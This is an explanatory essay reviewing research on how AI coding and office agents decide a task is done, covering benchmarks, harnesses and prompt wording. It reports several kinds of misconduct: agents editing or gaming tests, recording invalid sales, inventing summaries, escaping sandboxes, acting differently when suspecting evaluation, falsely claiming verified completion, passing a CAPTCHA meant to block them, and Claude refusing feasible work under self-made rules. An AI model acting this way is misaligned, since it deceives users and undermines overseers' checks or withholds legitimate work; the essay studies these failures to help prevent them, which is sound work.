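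The same approach had much less effect on the larger tasks. GPT-5 cheated on 66% of the SWE-bench issues with conflicting tests when given a loose prompt, and on 54% when given the strict guidance. Claude Opus 4.1's rate fell from 55% to 50%. On the one-off versions, with strict guidance, GPT-5 cheated on 2.9% of the short problems and 76% of the issues. A developer who tried the wording only on short problems would have thought it had stopped the cheating. However, agents working on the issues also had tools and could edit the tests, so task size may not be the only reason for the difference.

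Some models broke the rule. When they cheated on issues with conflicting tests, the Claude models and Qwen3-Coder modified the tests more than 79% of the time. GPT-5 and o3 used a wider mix of methods, many of which left the tests untouched. Making the test files read-only blocks only cheating that modifies them, and it helped most with Opus 4.1. Hiding the tests reduced cheating to almost nothing, but agents then solved fewer of the original issues.

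Zhong and colleagues found a more effective measure for some models, which was to let agents end the run by submitting a phrase that asked for human help. The strict prompt had already told agents to stop when they found a flawed test, but the harness gave them feedback and another turn after each failed submission. With the new option, GPT-5's cheating on the issues with conflicting tests fell from 54% to 9%, and o3's from 49% to 12%. Opus 4.1's rate changed much less.

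A ban on gaming tests also depends on the agent recognising that it is gaming one. In one task, Opus 4.1 had to make Django use current names for two database settings instead of outdated ones. The altered test required an outdated name to take priority when both were present. Opus wrote code that did this and justified it as "backward compatibility", and a second Claude model checking for cheating accepted the explanation. Zhong and colleagues couldn't tell whether Opus had invented an excuse or misunderstood the task. If it had misunderstood, an instruction not to game the test would probably have made no difference.

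### Eight settings, five of them outside coding

Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, looked for specification gaming in a wider range of work.

| Setting | What counted as gaming |
|---|---|
| Customer service | Leaving out the link for rating the agent more often with hostile customers than with friendly ones |
| Email assistant | Hiding an email that suggests a rival email assistant more often than one that suggests a rival Slack assistant |
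| Sales | Reaching a sales quota by recording an invalid sale |
| Multiple choice, score revealed | Giving a wrong answer that the prompt says will score highest |
| Multiple choice, rewarded action | Choosing a misaligned action that the prompt says will earn a high reward |
| Data entry | Inventing a summary of an article whose file is empty |
| Easy programming problems | Passing every test, including one that expects a wrong answer |
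| Hard programming problems | The same, on harder problems |

Every frontier model sometimes gamed in most of the settings. On average, Grok 4 gamed most often, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 least often. Averaged across models, the rates were highest on easy programming problems, in the multiple-choice setting with the score revealed, and in sales. The order of the settings differed between models, so a model's gaming rate in one setting is a poor guide to its behaviour in another.

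Some of the rates are less convincing than others. In the customer service and email settings, the rate is a difference between two percentages, with negative differences counted as zero, so chance alone can produce a small positive result. In the multiple-choice settings, the task could reasonably be read as asking for either the correct answer or the one that scores. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues accept that some settings may be ambiguous, but point out that in most of them at least one model rarely gamed the scoring.

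They also examined where the behaviour comes from. Reasoning models are trained partly through reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that score well, often on an automatic check. In four pairs of open models, the version with this training gamed more often than the one it was built from. The relative increases ranged from 32% to 170% (a rise from 10% of runs to 27%, for example, is a 170% increase). The average increase was 301% in the coding settings and 43% in the others. Every model's training included mathematics and coding problems, so gaming may have spread from there to other kinds of work. Part of the increase is probably due to greater skill, because some of the earlier models couldn't get far enough in settings like data entry to game them.

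More reasoning doesn't seem to prevent gaming. All six models that Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared gamed more often at high reasoning effort than at low, though for three of them the difference was within the margin of error. The effect also varied between settings, and in the sales setting more reasoning made the Claude models game less often but o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro more often. With no reasoning at all, the two Claude models gamed at least as often as they did at high effort.

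Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues then tried two kinds of added instruction, one of which gave the model a fallback when it couldn't do the task honestly. In data entry, the instruction told the model to leave out any article it couldn't summarise, and gaming fell to 7% for Grok 4 and below 3% for every other model. The original prompt had asked for an answer for every file, so the instruction may have worked partly by making clear that omissions were acceptable. On the programming problems, the model could end the session and report the faulty test, which tended to help less. Across these three settings, the option greatly reduced gaming by the OpenAI and xAI models but left the rest unchanged or slightly worse. Opus 4.1 also responded weakly to a similar option in ImpossibleBench.

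The other instruction prohibited the specific shortcut in each setting. It reduced average gaming for every model except Sonnet 3.7, which rarely gamed to begin with. Gaming fell almost to zero in sales but much less on the programming problems.

The wording may explain part of this difference. The original sales prompt called the quota the agent's "top priority" and only asked it to "avoid" large discounts and a product that was about to be discontinued, so an agent could fairly conclude that the quota came first. The stricter version used "NEVER, under any circumstances" for four things: discounts over 10%, the discontinued product, sales the customer hadn't confirmed, and sales that belonged to a colleague. The agent's inbox contained four invalid sales, one of each kind, so the prohibition covered every available shortcut. The programming prompt asked for a general solution, banned hard-coded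 answers and instructed the model to report incorrect tests. But the study counted any program that passed the faulty test, whether or not its answers were hard-coded.

Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues warn that prohibitions will probably work less well in real use, because users don't know every shortcut in advance.

### Results from newer models

Anthropic has run impossible tasks on its own models since at least the Claude 4 system card of May 2025, though Anthropic (2025) later had to correct the figures. *System Card* (2026), which Anthropic published for Claude Mythos Preview in April, is the apparent source of a comparison with and without a prohibition. An online summary, *Reward Hacking*, gives these rates of gaming:

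| Model and task | No prohibition | With prohibition |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, coding | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Opus 4.6, coding | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Mythos Preview, operating a computer | 13.3% | 3.8% |
| Opus 4.6, operating a computer | 24.0% | 31.6% |

The prohibition coincided with less gaming in three of the four comparisons and more in the fourth. The coding figures are all multiples of 2.5%, so they could come from as few as 40 attempts each. With so few attempts, even the fall from 37.5% to 20% might be chance. The rise for Opus 4.6 could also be chance, but the prohibition gave no sign of helping that model operate a computer, though it seemed to help it a little with coding.

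Differences between current models can be much larger than the effect of a prohibition. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*, which relays a TechCrunch article, reports the startup Gray Swan's results on 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra had a gaming rate of 0.8%, Claude Opus 5.5 4.1%, SpaceXAI's Grok 4.7 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8%. There may be little left to prohibit with Astra in scenarios like these, but users of Gemini 3.8 Flash shouldn't rely on the 2025 results for GPT-5.

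Anthropic's recent models have also improved on a test in which most tasks were impossible without escaping a sandbox (an isolated environment), which Anthropic had deliberately weakened. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 had described that model as less likely than its predecessors to ignore explicit constraints, which may well be true, although 21% is still a high rate.

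The low rate for Mythos 5.2 may not carry over to ordinary work, because the model is more likely than other recent Claude models to suspect that it is being tested. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) notes that this suspicion appeared to shape a substantive choice in 43% of transcripts from a separate Anthropic audit, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema complains that Anthropic doesn't estimate how much the suspicion changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Without that estimate, we can't tell how much of the improvement users will see.

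### Shortcuts that nobody named

A prohibition might prevent only the shortcuts it names, or the model might infer the intention behind it and avoid other shortcuts too.

The ImpossibleBench results mostly favour the narrow reading. GPT-5 and o3 were emphatically told to leave the tests alone, from which a person would easily infer that they should pass the tests honestly. The models still took other shortcuts on more than 85% of problems. Zhong and colleagues had no version without the order, so it may have prevented some cheating, but it clearly didn't prevent most of it. The sales result also fits the narrow reading, since the prohibition worked best where it listed everything. However, sales rules are also easier to follow than an instruction to ignore a faulty test while the harness keeps reporting a failure.

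The best evidence for the broad reading comes from the airline task in which Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the company's policy. Anthropic's system card, as quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.5*, reports that the model stopped using the loophole once the policy said it was meant to prevent any path to modification, not just direct modification, even though the new wording didn't name the particular route. This is one case without published rates, and the model didn't infer the intent from the original rule but had to be told.

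A bare prohibition seems to prevent little beyond the shortcuts it lists, but in at least some models, stating its purpose can extend it to unlisted ones. "Do not game the check" is broad, but it leaves the agent to decide what the check is for. It would be better to tell the agent that the comparison exists so the accountant can rely on the file, and that the agent must not alter the sales report, the invoices or the comparison to make the totals agree.

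The instructions should also give the agent something acceptable to do when the totals don't agree, and specify how much of the work to stop, because models can be too cautious as well. *Anthropic отрицает, что обучала Claude саботажу пользователей* (2026), a Russian news report, quotes an Anthropic representative saying that Claude sometimes follows rules it has made up so strictly that it refuses actions available to it. In Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5.2 stopped without running an experiment in 63% of moderately difficult sessions on open research questions. It left feasible programming work unfinished in 6% to 13% of medium and hard sessions, compared with 4% for Fable 5.1. These rules didn't come from users' prompts, but a vague warning about gaming could plausibly encourage the same habit. The manager could ask the agent to report any difference it can't resolve and continue with the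 parts of the export that don't depend on it.

Where possible, the manager should also give the agent read-only access to the sales report. The agent then cannot take the most obvious shortcut, editing the report, however it interprets the instruction.

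## Using the same criteria on other kinds of task

Criteria for the invoice export are easy to write because the manager can compare the file with an existing sales report. Other tasks offer less to compare with. The table below starts with the kind of task where checks can capture most of what someone wants.

| Kind of task | What a definition of done can name | What it leaves to judgement |
|---|---|---|
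| Port of existing software | The same output as the original for the same input, and limits on speed | Which of the original's faults to keep |
| New feature | Behaviour, including errors and saved data, and what must keep working | Whether the user needs the feature in this form |
| Interface or design | Working controls, readable text, agreed style rules | Whether the design is coherent, original or pleasant |
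| Research or advice | Real sources, accurate quotations, answers to listed questions | Whether the conclusion follows and what is missing |

In a port, the original program shows the expected behaviour in many cases that nobody thought to write down. A developer who ports a data table, for example, doesn't have to specify what a second click on a column header should do. But comparing the port with the original only reveals differences in what somebody checks, so the LLM's rewrite of SQLite could pass its tests even though its lookups were very slow. A new feature has no original to compare against, so somebody has to write down the expected behaviour.

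### New features and the 80% rule

Qiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *JoyFrontBench*, did this for 100 web interfaces, after interviewing more than 30 practitioners at the Chinese retailer JD.com. Agents receive a specification but never see the 2,596 criteria. Some criteria are mandatory because the user's main workflow depends on them, and a task with at least one of these is a core task. An application succeeds only if it runs and every core task meets two conditions:

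- All its mandatory criteria pass.
- At least 80% of all its criteria pass.

Five models averaged 87.7% on individual tasks, but only 51.5% of their applications succeeded. This is probably largely because small failure rates add up across core tasks, as they did across the requirements in *SWE-Clar*.

One application, a personal finance dashboard, failed despite a task score of 90.5%. When the evaluator entered a transfer of −5, the dashboard dropped the minus sign and asked the evaluator to confirm a $5.00 transfer. The budget view also didn't change after a valid transfer. Mandatory criteria expose faults like these that an average score hides.

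The 80% rule is harder to defend. An animation of an octopus playing the drums met all six mandatory criteria but failed because the octopus's arms didn't taper naturally and the drums didn't move when struck. Some users would probably have accepted it. The rule is also stricter than it sounds, because a task with four or fewer criteria must meet all of them. On the 30 problems that Qiao and colleagues used to choose the threshold, 86.6% of core tasks allowed no failures. Lowering the threshold to 75% would have raised the success rate on those problems from 50.9% to 58.2%. Counting the criteria first would show how strict an 80% threshold would be in another definition of done.

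GPT-5.5 gave the verdicts and agreed with human reviewers on 83.5% of 726 criteria. One wrong verdict on a mandatory criterion can reverse the result for a whole application. Qiao and colleagues didn't compare the final decisions with human ones, so the 51.5% is a rough figure.

They also kept subjective questions about presentation out of the acceptance rule. For these, the judge decides whether the application or a reference version is better. Visual quality had the lowest average score of eight capabilities, 70.5%, compared with 95.3% for responding to clicks and other input. The low score may be partly due to the scoring method, because a tie with the reference earns only half marks.

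### Turning taste into criteria

Anthropic has published an account by one of its developers of an attempt to make design gradable. Claude couldn't consistently answer whether a design was beautiful, so the developer replaced that question with four criteria:

- **Design quality:** Colours, type, layout and images form a coherent whole with a distinct mood.
- **Originality:** A human designer would recognise deliberate choices. Unmodified stock components fail, as do signs of AI generation such as purple gradients over white cards.
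- **Craft:** Spacing, contrast and the hierarchy of type are sound.
- **Functionality:** Users can tell what the page does and find its main actions.

The first two criteria carried more weight because Claude already did well on the others. A generator agent made a web page. An evaluator agent opened it in a browser, scored it and wrote a critique, and the two repeated this for 5 to 15 rounds. The evaluator also had examples with scores that reflected the developer's preferences. The results therefore still depended on the developer's taste, and somebody who reuses the four criteria without the examples may get quite different scores.

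Even the first version of a page was noticeably better than one made without such prompting. The evaluator had given no feedback at that point, so the criteria probably helped. Scores then rose and levelled off, although the developer sometimes preferred a middle version to the last one. An unintended effect was that the phrase "museum quality" in the criteria made different designs look more alike.

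The developer then adapted the method to whole applications. A planner expanded a request of one to four sentences into a product specification. It left out technical details because a mistake in them could spread through the whole build. Before each stage, the generator proposed what it would build and how to verify it, and the evaluator reviewed the proposal until they agreed. One of these agreements, called "sprint contracts", had 27 criteria for a game's level editor. The general criteria became product depth, functionality, visual design and code quality, and a stage failed if it scored low on any of them.

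In the main comparison, the task was to build a tool for making retro video games. An agent working alone produced an application whose games didn't respond to the controls. The three agents produced a playable game, at more than 20 times the cost. The game still had faults, such as a wall the player couldn't get past and a character that sank into platforms.

At first, the evaluator found real problems, dismissed them as unimportant, and approved the application. The developer had to read its logs and revise its instructions several times, and the evaluator still missed bugs in features it hadn't explored. Later, with a newer model, it found that the record button in a music program didn't record, but it couldn't judge the music because Claude can't hear.

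This is a laboratory's report on its own product, and the person who designed the system also judged the results. The comparison changed the planning, the contracts, the evaluator and the budget all at once, so it can't show how much the criteria contributed. The developer also didn't report what a single agent could have done with 20 times the money.

Anthropic now sells a similar feature, in which a grader checks an agent's work against a user's rubric. Anthropic claims in *New in Claude Managed Agents* that this raised task success by up to 10 points over a standard prompting loop. It also claims the feature works for subjective qualities such as a brand's voice, but the separate results it gives are for producing Word and PowerPoint files.

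### Research, advice and requests that need questioning

Anthropic's example for research is a one-page brief on the economics of fast charging for electric cars. A grader opens every cited page, searches for the quoted words, checks that they support the claim, and scores the brief's coverage against a seven-item list. In the example, the grader catches a citation of a press release where the rubric required a company's annual report. These are good checks, but a brief could pass them all while accurately quoting only one side of a dispute, and someone still has to decide whether the seven items were the right ones.

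Advice can also mean telling the user that the request is mistaken. In *sudo L7* (Heiner, Niebres and colleagues, 2026), ten of the 60 software tasks contain a false premise that the agent should refute. Senior engineers wrote the tasks, which have 1,287 criteria in total, for working code but also for such things as verification, communication and truthful reporting. An attempt passes only if it meets every criterion in the two most serious classes, and 54% of those criteria don't concern whether the code works.

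In one task, a user of a charity app asked for a way to split donations between organisations. Claude Opus 5.5 built one, and all 267 of its tests passed. But the app could already split donations, and Opus had come across the code for it. Under a definition of done based on the request, the duplicate would have counted as done. In another task, the user asks the agent to fix a typo in a file that controls servers. The fix is trivial, but deploying it could replace a load balancer, which distributes traffic between servers, so a good agent would warn the user first.

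An agent can also fail because of how it reports its work. In a task about unreliable fraud labels, Opus repaired more than Claude Sonnet 5.5 did, but failed because it announced "I've fixed the fraud labeling" while known problems remained.

Heiner and colleagues publish only an invented criterion, to protect the real tasks. In it, a user wants a program to acknowledge failed messages from partners so the partners stop resending them. The agent must either make sure no message is lost or warn the user about the risk. The grader is instructed to accept any design that achieves this. Writing a criterion as "prevent this harm or warn me about it" makes it easier to reuse, because it doesn't assume a particular solution.

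In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest pass rate, 52.2%. GPT-6 Astra passed 31.1% of the tasks, and 13 of the 19 models passed less than 19%. Agents probably do better than this on ordinary requests, because each task was built around a point where a leading model had failed. The rates also don't show whether agents would do better if they were told the criteria, because they never see them. Adding "tell me if this already exists" to the donation request might have been enough, but Heiner and colleagues didn't test such additions.

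### Training a model to finish

Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026), in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, changed the model instead of the request. They work at Surge AI, the company behind sudo L7, which also supplied the training tasks. They trained Kimi K2.7 Code, an open model, by reinforcement learning on 1,700 coding tasks. Each specification listed its requirements in a form that hidden checks could test. The reward for an attempt was:

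- the share of requested checks that passed, if every existing test still passed
- zero, if any existing test broke.

An attempt that met 3 of 12 requested checks scored 0.25, while one that met all 12 but broke an existing test scored 0. The 700 command-line tasks had no existing tests, so only the first line of the criteria applied to them.

Partial credit matters because this kind of training compares eight attempts at the same task, and the model learns nothing if all eight earn the same reward. Suppose the model solves a task one time in ten. If attempts are graded only pass or fail, all eight get the same result with probability 0.9⁸ + 0.1⁸, or about 43%. With partial credit, eight failed attempts can earn different rewards, so the model can still learn from them.

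| Benchmark | Before training | After training | Gain in points (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | 60.1% | 64.8% | 4.7 (−0.2 to 9.7) |
| DeepSWE | 31.0% | 43.4% | 12.4 (−0.2 to 24.4) |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 67.4% | 82.0% | 14.6 (1.8 to 26.8) |
| Terminal-Bench 3 | 1.4% | 12.1% | 10.7 (2.5 to 20.8) |
| Terminal-Bench 4 | 0.0% | 7.6% | 7.6 (0.6 to 16.5) |
| SWE-Marathon | 5.0% | 25.0% | 20.0 (−3.2 to 42.3) |

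The gains on individual benchmarks are imprecise. The largest was from 1 of 20 tasks solved to 5, and the trained model ran each benchmark only once. Two of the starting scores came from public leaderboards. But the pooled gain was 7.0 points, with an interval from 3.0 to 11.0, so the training very probably helped.

Mehta and colleagues conclude that what transferred was "a way of finishing work" rather than knowledge of particular fields. They found that the trained model treated every part of the specification as binding. In one task with 20 requirements, the original model built almost everything but put two functions in the wrong place, so it failed 16 of 137 tests. The trained model put them where the specification required and passed every test. Such near misses were common, and the original model's median failed run on DeepSWE passed 86% of the requested tests.

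This shows that there was room for better finishing, but not that better finishing caused the gains. Mehta and colleagues don't report how close the trained model's failures came to passing. They also read pairs of runs only from tasks that the original model failed and the trained model passed. A passing run has met every tested requirement, so it will look more thorough than a failed one whatever the training taught. Tasks that only the original model solved would have been a useful comparison. Protecting existing behaviour can't explain much of the DeepSWE gain, since 84% of the original model's failed runs there had broken no existing test.

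All six benchmarks involve programming or command-line work, so the model may simply have become better at that kind of work. An earlier study from the same company is more convincing on this point. In *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering*, Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026) trained a different model on 363 office tasks, none of which involved software engineering. Its score on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 20.5% to 26.3%. The share of runs in which it used a standard test program rose from 37.5% to 73.3% across all 731 tasks, not just the newly solved ones. In *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents*, Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026) report that the same training also helped on τ²-bench, which uses simulated customers.

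Even so, testing nearly doubled while the success rate rose by less than six percentage points, which means much of the extra testing didn't lead to a solution. The office training also began with 3,000 successful runs by another model, Kimi K2.6, whose habits the trained model may have copied. Ritchie and colleagues call their causal explanation a hypothesis and say greater persistence or better use of tools could account for some of the gain.

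Neither study shows what a user should write in a prompt. In both, the model attempted the same benchmark tasks before and after training, so the improvement did not come from a new instruction. The coding model also made roughly 14,000 scored attempts at tasks during training, and a sentence such as "treat the specification as a contract" gives a model no such practice. The effect of that sentence would need to be tested separately, and it could even be smaller for a trained model, if that model already behaves that way.

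The habit also has limits, because an agent that meets every stated requirement would still build the second donation system. The training tasks had clear, detailed specifications, and Mehta and colleagues didn't run their model on tasks like those in sudo L7.

### What to keep and what to rewrite

Deng, Huang and Zhao (2026), in *From Cases to Criteria*, studied how to reuse criteria that people wrote for judging other answers. They argue that the underlying requirement carries over, but the wording and the full list often don't. For example, a user wants a hotel for two nights at no more than $300 in total. The criteria for an earlier hotel request limit the price per night and don't mention fees. Criteria for a restaurant booking are more useful because they require the total to include the service charge.

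The method finds such shared requirements and adapts them to the new request. A model judge using the adapted criteria picked the answer people preferred 53.3% of the time, compared with 47.1% when a model wrote the criteria from the request alone and 75.1% when people wrote them for that request. It isn't clear that organising the old criteria by shared requirement caused the improvement, because the same procedure with an ordinary text search reached 53.0%.

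Criteria worked less well when reused across fields. On medical questions, the judge ranked a good answer above a bad one 47.9% of the time with criteria adapted from general tasks, and 52.0% with criteria adapted from other medical questions. This study tested criteria for judging answers, not for instructing agents, but the same problem probably arises when someone reuses a definition of done in an unfamiliar field.

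Suppose the manager now wants a market report and starts from the definition for the invoice export.

| Requirement to keep | Invoice export | Market report |
|---|---|---|
| Figures agree with an independent record | Totals match the quarterly sales report | Each figure matches the source it cites |
| Nobody sees data they shouldn't | Salespeople can export only their own customers' invoices | The report names no customer without permission |
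| The agent reports conflicts it can't settle | The export and the sales report disagree | Two sources give different market sizes |
| The final message claims only what the agent verified | Which checks ran, and which failed | Which sources the agent opened, and which it couldn't |

The manager has to write new checks for every row and decide again which failures would make the result useless. The column order and date range don't carry over. The reason needs rewriting too, since a report for choosing which country to enter next needs different evidence from one for setting next year's prices. Even then, no row covers whether the report recommends the right country, so somebody who knows the business has to read it.

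## Changing the tools, the model or the wording

A definition of done can also fail when the task stays the same. Suppose the manager still wants the invoice export but switches to another company's agent, or the supplier replaces the model, or a colleague rewords the instructions. The conditions still describe the right file, but the agent may act on them differently.

### The same model in different harnesses

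In *Finding the Right Fit*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran five models in four harnesses on three sets of tasks. They also tested Claude and GPT in their makers' own harnesses, which gave 66 combinations in total. The table shows how many tasks three of the models solved out of 63 hard command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 4.

| Model | OpenHands | DeepSeek Harness | PI | openJiuwen | Maker's own harness |
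|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 36 | 22 | 19 | 26 | 31 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 31 | 33 | 38 | 34 | 35 |
| Kimi K3 | 7 | 11 | 7 | 18 | Not tested |

Claude solved five more tasks than Astra in OpenHands and 19 fewer in PI. Each agent attempted each task only once, so Claude's lead in OpenHands could easily be chance, but the 24-task swing between the two harnesses is very unlikely to be. For four of the five models, the best harness also changed from one set of tasks to another. The fifth, Kimi, did best in openJiuwen on all three sets.

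Much of the difference seems to come from how a harness handles errors. PI sets no time limit on commands by default, and 34 runs got stuck on a command that never finished. Astra set its own limits on more than half of its commands, which may be why PI suited it. OpenHands ends a run when the agent keeps repeating the same failing action. This rule stopped 55 runs, including 48 in which Kimi kept omitting a required part of an edit command. A better definition of done would hardly have helped in these cases, because the runs ended before the agent had to decide whether it was finished.

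A harness can also override the agent's decision to stop. In one task, Astra met a CAPTCHA, a test meant to block automated visitors, and in three harnesses it asked the user to complete it. Two of them ended the run there, and Astra scored zero. The third, openJiuwen, automatically sent Astra messages to continue with the original task. After the second, Astra transcribed the audio version of the test, passed it and completed the task. Many users would prefer the runs that scored zero. If the manager's definition requires the agent to ask when a step needs a person, an automatic "continue" could undermine that requirement.

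Spending limits may not carry over either. Astra cost an average of $4.66 per task in PI and $19.94 in DeepSeek Harness, where it solved fewer tasks. A $10 cap that is generous in PI could stop many tasks early in DeepSeek Harness.

These results show how much success varies between harnesses. Li and colleagues didn't run the tasks with and without a definition of done, so the results don't show whether one becomes less useful when the harness changes. The evidence on written skills is more encouraging. In *Hierarchical Skill Evolution for Coding Agent* (2026), skills developed in one harness and used unchanged in another raised the share of solved issues by 3.1 to 7.3 percentage points over no skills in all four comparisons. *SkillOpt* (2026) also reports mostly positive transfer between harnesses. Both papers tested skills produced by their own methods, so hastily written instructions may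 do worse.

### What 45 failed runs reported

Kimi failed 45 of the 63 Terminal-Bench tasks in openJiuwen, its best harness. Li and colleagues reviewed all 45 and found that 35 ended with a final report, and in every report the agent claimed to have verified all the specified requirements. At least 35 of the 63 runs (56%) were therefore false completions. This rate is high, but it comes from one model in one harness on very difficult tasks.

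No harness showed the agent the check that the grader would apply, which Li and colleagues call the acceptance criterion, but the agent often knew the requirement. In one task, it had to design a chip for a simple game console. The chip's video output had to match a reference image exactly, but the agent didn't have the image. Kimi built its own model of the console to compare against, and its repairs reduced the differences more than a hundredfold. It then compared frame 60 from the console model with frame 40 from the chip, found no differences and reported a perfect match. The grader found 123 wrong pixels out of 61,440.

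openJiuwen had a safeguard against this, a prompt asking the agent to re-check every requirement before finishing. Kimi spent seven more turns on the console task, but used the same faulty comparison. The prompt appeared in 54 of the 63 runs and didn't decide the outcome in any of the pairs of runs that the researchers compared closely. "Verify every requirement" probably adds little when an agent can satisfy it by repeating its own bad check.

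Kimi also lacked the reference image in DeepSeek Harness, yet it fixed the remaining fault and passed every test. Li and colleagues' conclusion that checking can't replace supplying the criterion is therefore too strong. In three of the 35 false reports, the agent noticed a discrepancy but blamed something else, such as its own test program, and the grader's tests failed on that same point each time. Supplying a check would still help, as the sales report does for the invoice export.

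### Instructions that the harness doesn't pass on

A definition of done can also be lost when a manager switches between agents that load different instruction files. Ding, Liu and colleagues (2026) note in *OctoBench* that Claude Code automatically loads CLAUDE.md, while two other coding agents, Kilo and Droid, use AGENTS.md. *SkillBuffBench* (2026) describes the same difference between Claude Code and Codex. A manager who keeps the definition in one of these files may need to copy it into the other when changing agents.

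Even if the new harness loads the file, its system prompt may contradict the file. Ding and colleagues built 32 tasks with one deliberate contradiction each. The eight models they tested followed the system prompt over the project's documentation in 61% to 94% of cases, and the user's request over the documentation in 67% to 96%. The models are no longer current and the cases are few, but the results suggest that any rule the harness might contradict should go in the request itself.

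OctoBench's main set has 217 tasks, with an average of 33 checks per task on whether the agent followed its instructions. The models passed 80% to 86% of individual checks but passed every check on only 10% to 28% of tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 passed every check on 28% of tasks in Claude Code, 20% in Kilo and 40% in Droid. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 17%, 4% and 8%.

Ding and colleagues treat such differences as a lack of robustness between harnesses, but the tasks probably differed too. The overall averages are consistent with the separate scores only if about 176 of the tasks ran in Claude Code, 27 in Kilo and 14 in Droid. Fourteen tasks are too few to show much, and they may have been easier or harder than the rest.

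### One stopping rule, several models

The companies' own guides describe models that stop in different ways. Anthropic reports that on complex tasks, Claude Fable 5.1 sometimes ends its turn before the work is done, either by announcing its next step instead of taking it or by asking permission for a step that the request already covered. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is more sensitive than earlier models to instructions in AGENTS.md and skill files, and that unclear or conflicting instructions can make it pause. OpenAI also says the model tends to test small changes too broadly.

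By contrast, Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 5* advises users to delete instructions such as "include a final verification step", because the model already verifies its work and such instructions make it do too much. Anthropic also says Opus 5 may take steps nobody requested.

The table shows how two ordinary stopping rules might affect these models. The effects are inferences from the guides, and neither company publishes measurements of them.

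| Model | "Verify every requirement, and ask if anything is unclear" | "Keep going until the whole task is done" |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Stops to ask more often, and tests more than the change needs | Pauses less |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Has another reason to end its turn early | Finishes more of the work |
| Claude Opus 5 | Repeats checks it would have made anyway | May go further beyond the request |

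The first rule could make Astra stop before the export is finished and make Opus 5 keep working after the export is done. The second rule might correct Fable 5.1 but make Opus 5's habit worse. The manager could reduce that risk by adding a limit on scope, as Anthropic does in its suggested wording for Opus 5.

Instructions written to correct an older model can also remain in a file after that model is replaced. An October 2025 copy of Anthropic's *Claude 4 best practices* warned that models might wrap up work as they approached their context limit, and suggested telling them never to stop early for that reason. A newer model may not need this instruction, and one that follows files more closely could take it too far. OpenAI strongly recommends reviewing the files that Astra can read. It also suggests having the model name the skill file that made it pause and quote the relevant instruction,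 which would help the manager find an outdated rule.

Anthropic expects prompts for Fable 5 to work well on Fable 5.1 without changes. But it warns that the same effort setting doesn't correspond to the same amount of thinking on both models, so changing only the model name may still change how long the model works.

### Stating more, or leaving it to the model

A model change can also expose requirements that nobody wrote down. In *What Prompts Don't Say* (May 2025), Yang and colleagues compared three versions of GPT-4o and three of Llama 3. When a prompt left out a requirement, a new version met it more than 20% less often in 5.9% of cases. Drops this large were almost twice as common for unstated requirements as for stated ones.

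Stating every requirement can also lower accuracy. As Yang and colleagues put more requirements into a prompt, up to 19, the models' accuracy on the stated requirements fell by as much as 19%, with smaller models affected most. Their solution, choosing which requirements to state, improved accuracy by an average of 4.8% over other methods, and one version of it shortened the prompts by 43%.

The short prompts rely on the current model's defaults, so it would be safer to keep the omitted requirements in a separate list and check that they are still met whenever the model changes. Current models can probably follow longer lists of instructions, but the trade-off is likely to remain for any model with a limit on how many it can follow.

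Newer studies have moved written skills between models and measured the gain. In *Work2Skill* (2026), skills written by GPT-5.5 increased the number of computer tasks it completed from 15 to 31 out of 64. The same skills increased the number completed by Qwen3.5-9B, a much smaller model, from four to nine. GPT-5.5 gained 25 percentage points and Qwen3.5-9B about eight, although both roughly doubled their scores.

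*SkillGen* (2026) made 120 comparisons in which one model used a skill made with another. The skill did no harm in 70% of them, including 42% in which it added more than five points. In the other 30%, the model did worse than with no skill. The 70% figure overstates the method's success because it includes skills that the method had already switched off, which couldn't affect the score.

People who replace a model often change other things at the same time. *When the Model Retires* (2026), a study of open-source applications, found that developers of agent applications changed a median of 63 lines in five files when they switched models. If the export gets worse after such a switch, the new model may not be the cause.

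### Showing, telling and enforcing what is done

Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026), in *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, tested a completion rule and a change of wording. An agent manages a purchasing project with up to 18 steps, some of which depend on others. Over 44 turns, a simulated user asks for steps out of order, cancels one and brings up finished steps again. The agent carries out a step by writing a line with the step's code and a new work-order number, so a script can score the run. A run succeeds only if the agent performs every step it should and none that it shouldn't.

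The researchers compared four arrangements:

- **Transcript:** The agent has only the original brief and the conversation.
- **Checklist:** Each user message also carries an accurate list of which steps are ready, waiting, done or cancelled.
- **Directive:** A matcher, which is a separate call to the same model, works out which step the user means. A program then tells the agent what to do, for example "already DONE. Do not redo it."
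- **Gate:** The agent gets the same directive, and the program also refuses any work on a step that is waiting, cancelled or already done, unless the user has asked for it again.

With ten steps and no reasoning before each reply, the model Qwen3-235B succeeded in 38%, 55%, 84% and 98% of runs respectively. The checklist was always right, but the agent didn't always act on it. In one run, it noted that the checklist marked a step as done, then repeated it. With reasoning on, the rates were 80%, 80%, 88% and 95%, so the gate added much less.

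The checklist's position also mattered. Zhang and colleagues replayed the moments when Qwen3-235B might repeat a finished step. Adding the checklist to the user's message cut repeats from 21% to 10%, but adding it to the system prompt had no effect.

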